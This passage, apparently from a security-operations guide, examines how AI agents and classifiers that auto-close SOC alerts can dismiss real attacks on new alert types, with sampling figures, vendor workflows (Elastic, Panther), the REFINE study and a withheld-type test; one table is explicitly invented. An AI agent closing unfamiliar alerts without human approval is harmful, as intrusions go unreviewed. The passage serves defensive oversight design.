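Many trials will contain no attacks, as was the case during the five weeks at the educational institution. If the software and the analysts agree on 500 harmless alerts, the team still doesn't know whether the software would close an alert caused by a real attack. Engineers can test this by staging an attack. For the EMAIL_OTP rule, they could use a test administrator's credentials to create an extra account and then sign in to it with an emailed code. If the software would have closed the resulting alert,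 that alert type isn't ready for approval.

*Inside Elastic's agentic SOC* describes a similar practice in the SOC of Elastic, a software company that sells a SIEM. Elastic's software records an AI verdict on each case next to the analyst's reason for closing it. The two agreed about 60% of the time at first, then 92% after engineers gave the agents more context, including how analysts had closed cases from the same rule over the past 30 days.

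Elastic's analysts see the AI verdict before they decide, and they can accept it and close the case with one click. Some of their agreement with the AI may come from that convenience. Elastic gives no separate agreement figures for attacks or for new rules, which have no past cases to learn from.

### Grouping a new type and reading a sample

When many alerts of a new type arrive, analysts can group them by likely cause and judge each group separately. For the 5,000 sign-ins, they might separate accounts that the personnel software created from those that an administrator created by hand. They could read all the alerts for the manually created accounts, if there are few, and a random sample of the rest. The sample has to cover the whole period, because analysts who read only the first 20 alerts on Monday would miss an intruder who arrives on Thursday.

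If a share *q* of a large group is malicious, a random sample of *n* alerts contains at least one malicious alert with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ:

| Malicious share of the group | Chance that 20 alerts include one | Alerts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |

An analyst can review 20 alerts in less than three hours, but if 1% of the group is malicious, the analyst would miss the malicious alerts four times out of five. Reading 299 alerts would take one analyst a full working week.

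The earlier example had five attacks among 5,000 sign-ins, or 0.1%. Because that group is finite, a sample of about 2,250 would be enough for a 95% chance of including at least one attack. Reading them would still take 300 hours, and the sample might contain only one of the five attacks.

A small sample can show that a group is mostly harmless, but finding a few attacks requires checking every alert. For example, software could compare all 5,000 accounts with the personnel records and leave analysts only those without a match. Analysts would then use their sample to test whether the check works.

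DeepCASE had the same weakness. In the first month, 238 of its 1,642 groups contained events of more than one risk level. Van Ede and colleagues calculated that ten samples from such a group gave about 85% confidence in its label, while 95% confidence required 95 samples and 99% required 262. If the sampled events include both harmless and malicious ones, they advise analysts to inspect the whole group.

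### Retraining without automatic approval

Analysts' decisions on a new type become training data for the next version of the classifier. In one experiment, adding newly labelled groups every month raised DeepCASE's coverage from 87.38% to 93.29%, and daily updates raised it only slightly more, to 94.23%. The gain came from the new groups, while the network's own predictions sometimes became less confident because it had learned that the same context could lead to either an old or a new kind of event.

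Retraining can also weaken a check for new identifiers. Once the training data include some harmless EMAIL_OTP alerts, the check no longer stops the classifier from closing alerts of that type, even though the classifier has never been trained on an EMAIL_OTP attack. The team should therefore approve alert types for closure separately from retraining, so that a new model can't close a type merely because it has been trained to score it.

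### Why a pause needs an owner and a deadline

The company could pause each EMAIL_OTP alert until the personnel system receives the day's new records. If the records arrive at six in the evening and confirm that the account belongs to a new employee, the software can close the alert, as long as someone has approved this check. An alert that still has no match after six is harder to handle.

A pause needs a deadline because some evidence never arrives. It also needs an owner, such as the analyst in charge of the shift, who receives the alert when the time runs out. An alert that belongs to the whole team can wait indefinitely while everyone assumes someone else is handling it.

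When a classifier pauses an alert, its real default is whatever happens if no one answers by the deadline. If the alert then closes after 24 hours, the company has chosen to close unfamiliar alerts a day late. The dashboard may show thousands of paused alerts and no automatic closures on the first day, but an intruder's alert still closes without review if no one answers. If the alert goes to the shift's lead analyst instead, the default is escalation with a delay.

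A ticketing system that closes any ticket nobody has touched for 30 days can accidentally close alerts that were paused without a deadline.

Many paused alerts can also reach their deadlines at the same time. If all 5,000 sign-ins wait for the six o'clock records and the check settles 80% of them, the evening shift receives the remaining 1,000 alerts at once, which would take 133 hours to read. The owner needs authority to treat them as one case, call in help or restrict the accounts overnight.

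### What product settings reveal

In *Alert Triage and Automation*, the vendor Panther says customers can set confidence thresholds for each severity level and detection type. The product closes an alert it classifies as benign if its confidence meets the threshold, and records its reasoning. It can also return the verdict "inconclusive".

With a threshold for each detection type, a customer could create an approved list by allowing automatic closure for some types and not for the rest. But the description gives no default for types without their own threshold. If they inherit a general threshold, a new rule's alerts can be closed automatically from the first day. A buyer should ask Panther which default applies and then test it.

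*Inside Elastic InfoSec's agentic SOC* describes Elastic's workflow in more detail. An engineer must first connect a detection rule to the workflow, and tags on the rule determine which checks run. For an alert involving an internet address, the workflow runs up to 16 database queries. If any of them links the address to known company activity, such as a recent low-risk sign-in, the workflow closes the alert. A query that finds nothing leaves the alert open.

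An AI agent then examines the remaining alerts. If it returns "false positive" with high confidence, the workflow closes the alert. Otherwise, the workflow opens a case. More agents investigate the case, and the last one can close it if it also returns "false positive" with high confidence. Every closure includes a reason that analysts can search for.

Most of this errs towards keeping alerts open, but nothing in the description reserves new alert types for human review. Elastic warns that a rule without the right tag skips some checks. The agent still receives that rule's alerts and can close them. The safest point to require a person's approval would be the first step, when an engineer connects the rule.

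The two Elastic accounts also show why approval has to depend on the rule. One lists "New Employee" as a reason to close an alert, while the workflow in the other treats anyone who joined within the past 90 days as a higher-risk user. Either reading could be right for a particular rule, and somebody would have to decide which applies to EMAIL_OTP alerts.

### A research design for one alert type

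*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes software that approves automation separately for each alert type. Each deployment handles a single rule or detection scenario. A language-model agent follows written triage instructions, which the system repeatedly revises using 100 past alerts and analysts' decisions on them. A version of the instructions qualifies only if the agent catches every threat among the 100 alerts when using it. If no version qualifies, analysts keep handling all the alerts.

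The researchers tested four alert types from a large company's SOC, each on 150 later alerts. REFINE caught every threat for three of the types. For the fourth, which concerned suspicious programs running on computers, it caught 80.7% on average, missing about 12 of 60. The instructions for that type had caught all 40 threats in the earlier data, but REFINE had chosen the instructions to fit those threats. Even on fresh data, catching 40 out of 40 would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 7%.

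Another alert type covered attempts to steal stored password data. Most of its harmless alerts in the later period came from programs that had not appeared before. REFINE correctly dismissed 87.5% of the harmless alerts from familiar programs but only 47.4% of those from new ones. It still caught every threat, so the change in the company's software led to extra reviews instead of missed attacks.

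After deployment, analysts check a sample of the closed alerts, and a single missed threat triggers another revision. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this check finds mistakes only after they happen. A new alert type has no past alerts from which to write instructions, so its alerts would go to analysts first.

### Testing what a system does with a withheld type

A team can find out its system's real default before a new rule goes live by hiding an old alert type from the system and watching what happens when it returns. Tests such as CADE's did this with malware families, and the same approach works for alerts:

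1. Choose several types whose past alerts include known attacks, and withhold them one at a time. If two rules detect nearly the same activity, withhold both.
2. Remove the type's alerts from everything the system learned from, including the data that set its thresholds, its tables of past investigation rates and any past cases that an agent can search.
3. Retrain the system and replay the type's alerts in their original order, with the normal settings for failed checks and expired pauses.
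4. Count the alerts that the system closes, escalates and pauses, and follow each paused alert past its deadline. Report attacks separately, by type.

A language model may have learned about the activity in its general training, which the team can't undo. In that case, the test shows how the agent behaves without local history, which it will also lack when a new rule starts.

Invented results for three withheld types show why the counts have to stay separate:

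| Withheld type | Closed at once | Escalated at once | Paused, then closed | Paused, then escalated | Attacks closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud sign-in | 430 | 20 | 45 | 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Mail forwarding | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Port scan | 3,900 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 35 |

Overall, the system closed five of 50 attacks, or 10%, but those included four of the five attacks behind cloud sign-in alerts. Most of the pauses for that alert type also turned out to be closures. The system closed none of the ten mail-forwarding attacks, though with so few attacks the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

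If the system closes alerts of a withheld type, the team can trace each closure to its cause, such as an empty history field or a general threshold, fix it, and rerun the test. The team should also rerun the test whenever it changes the model, because a new model can have a different default under the same instructions.
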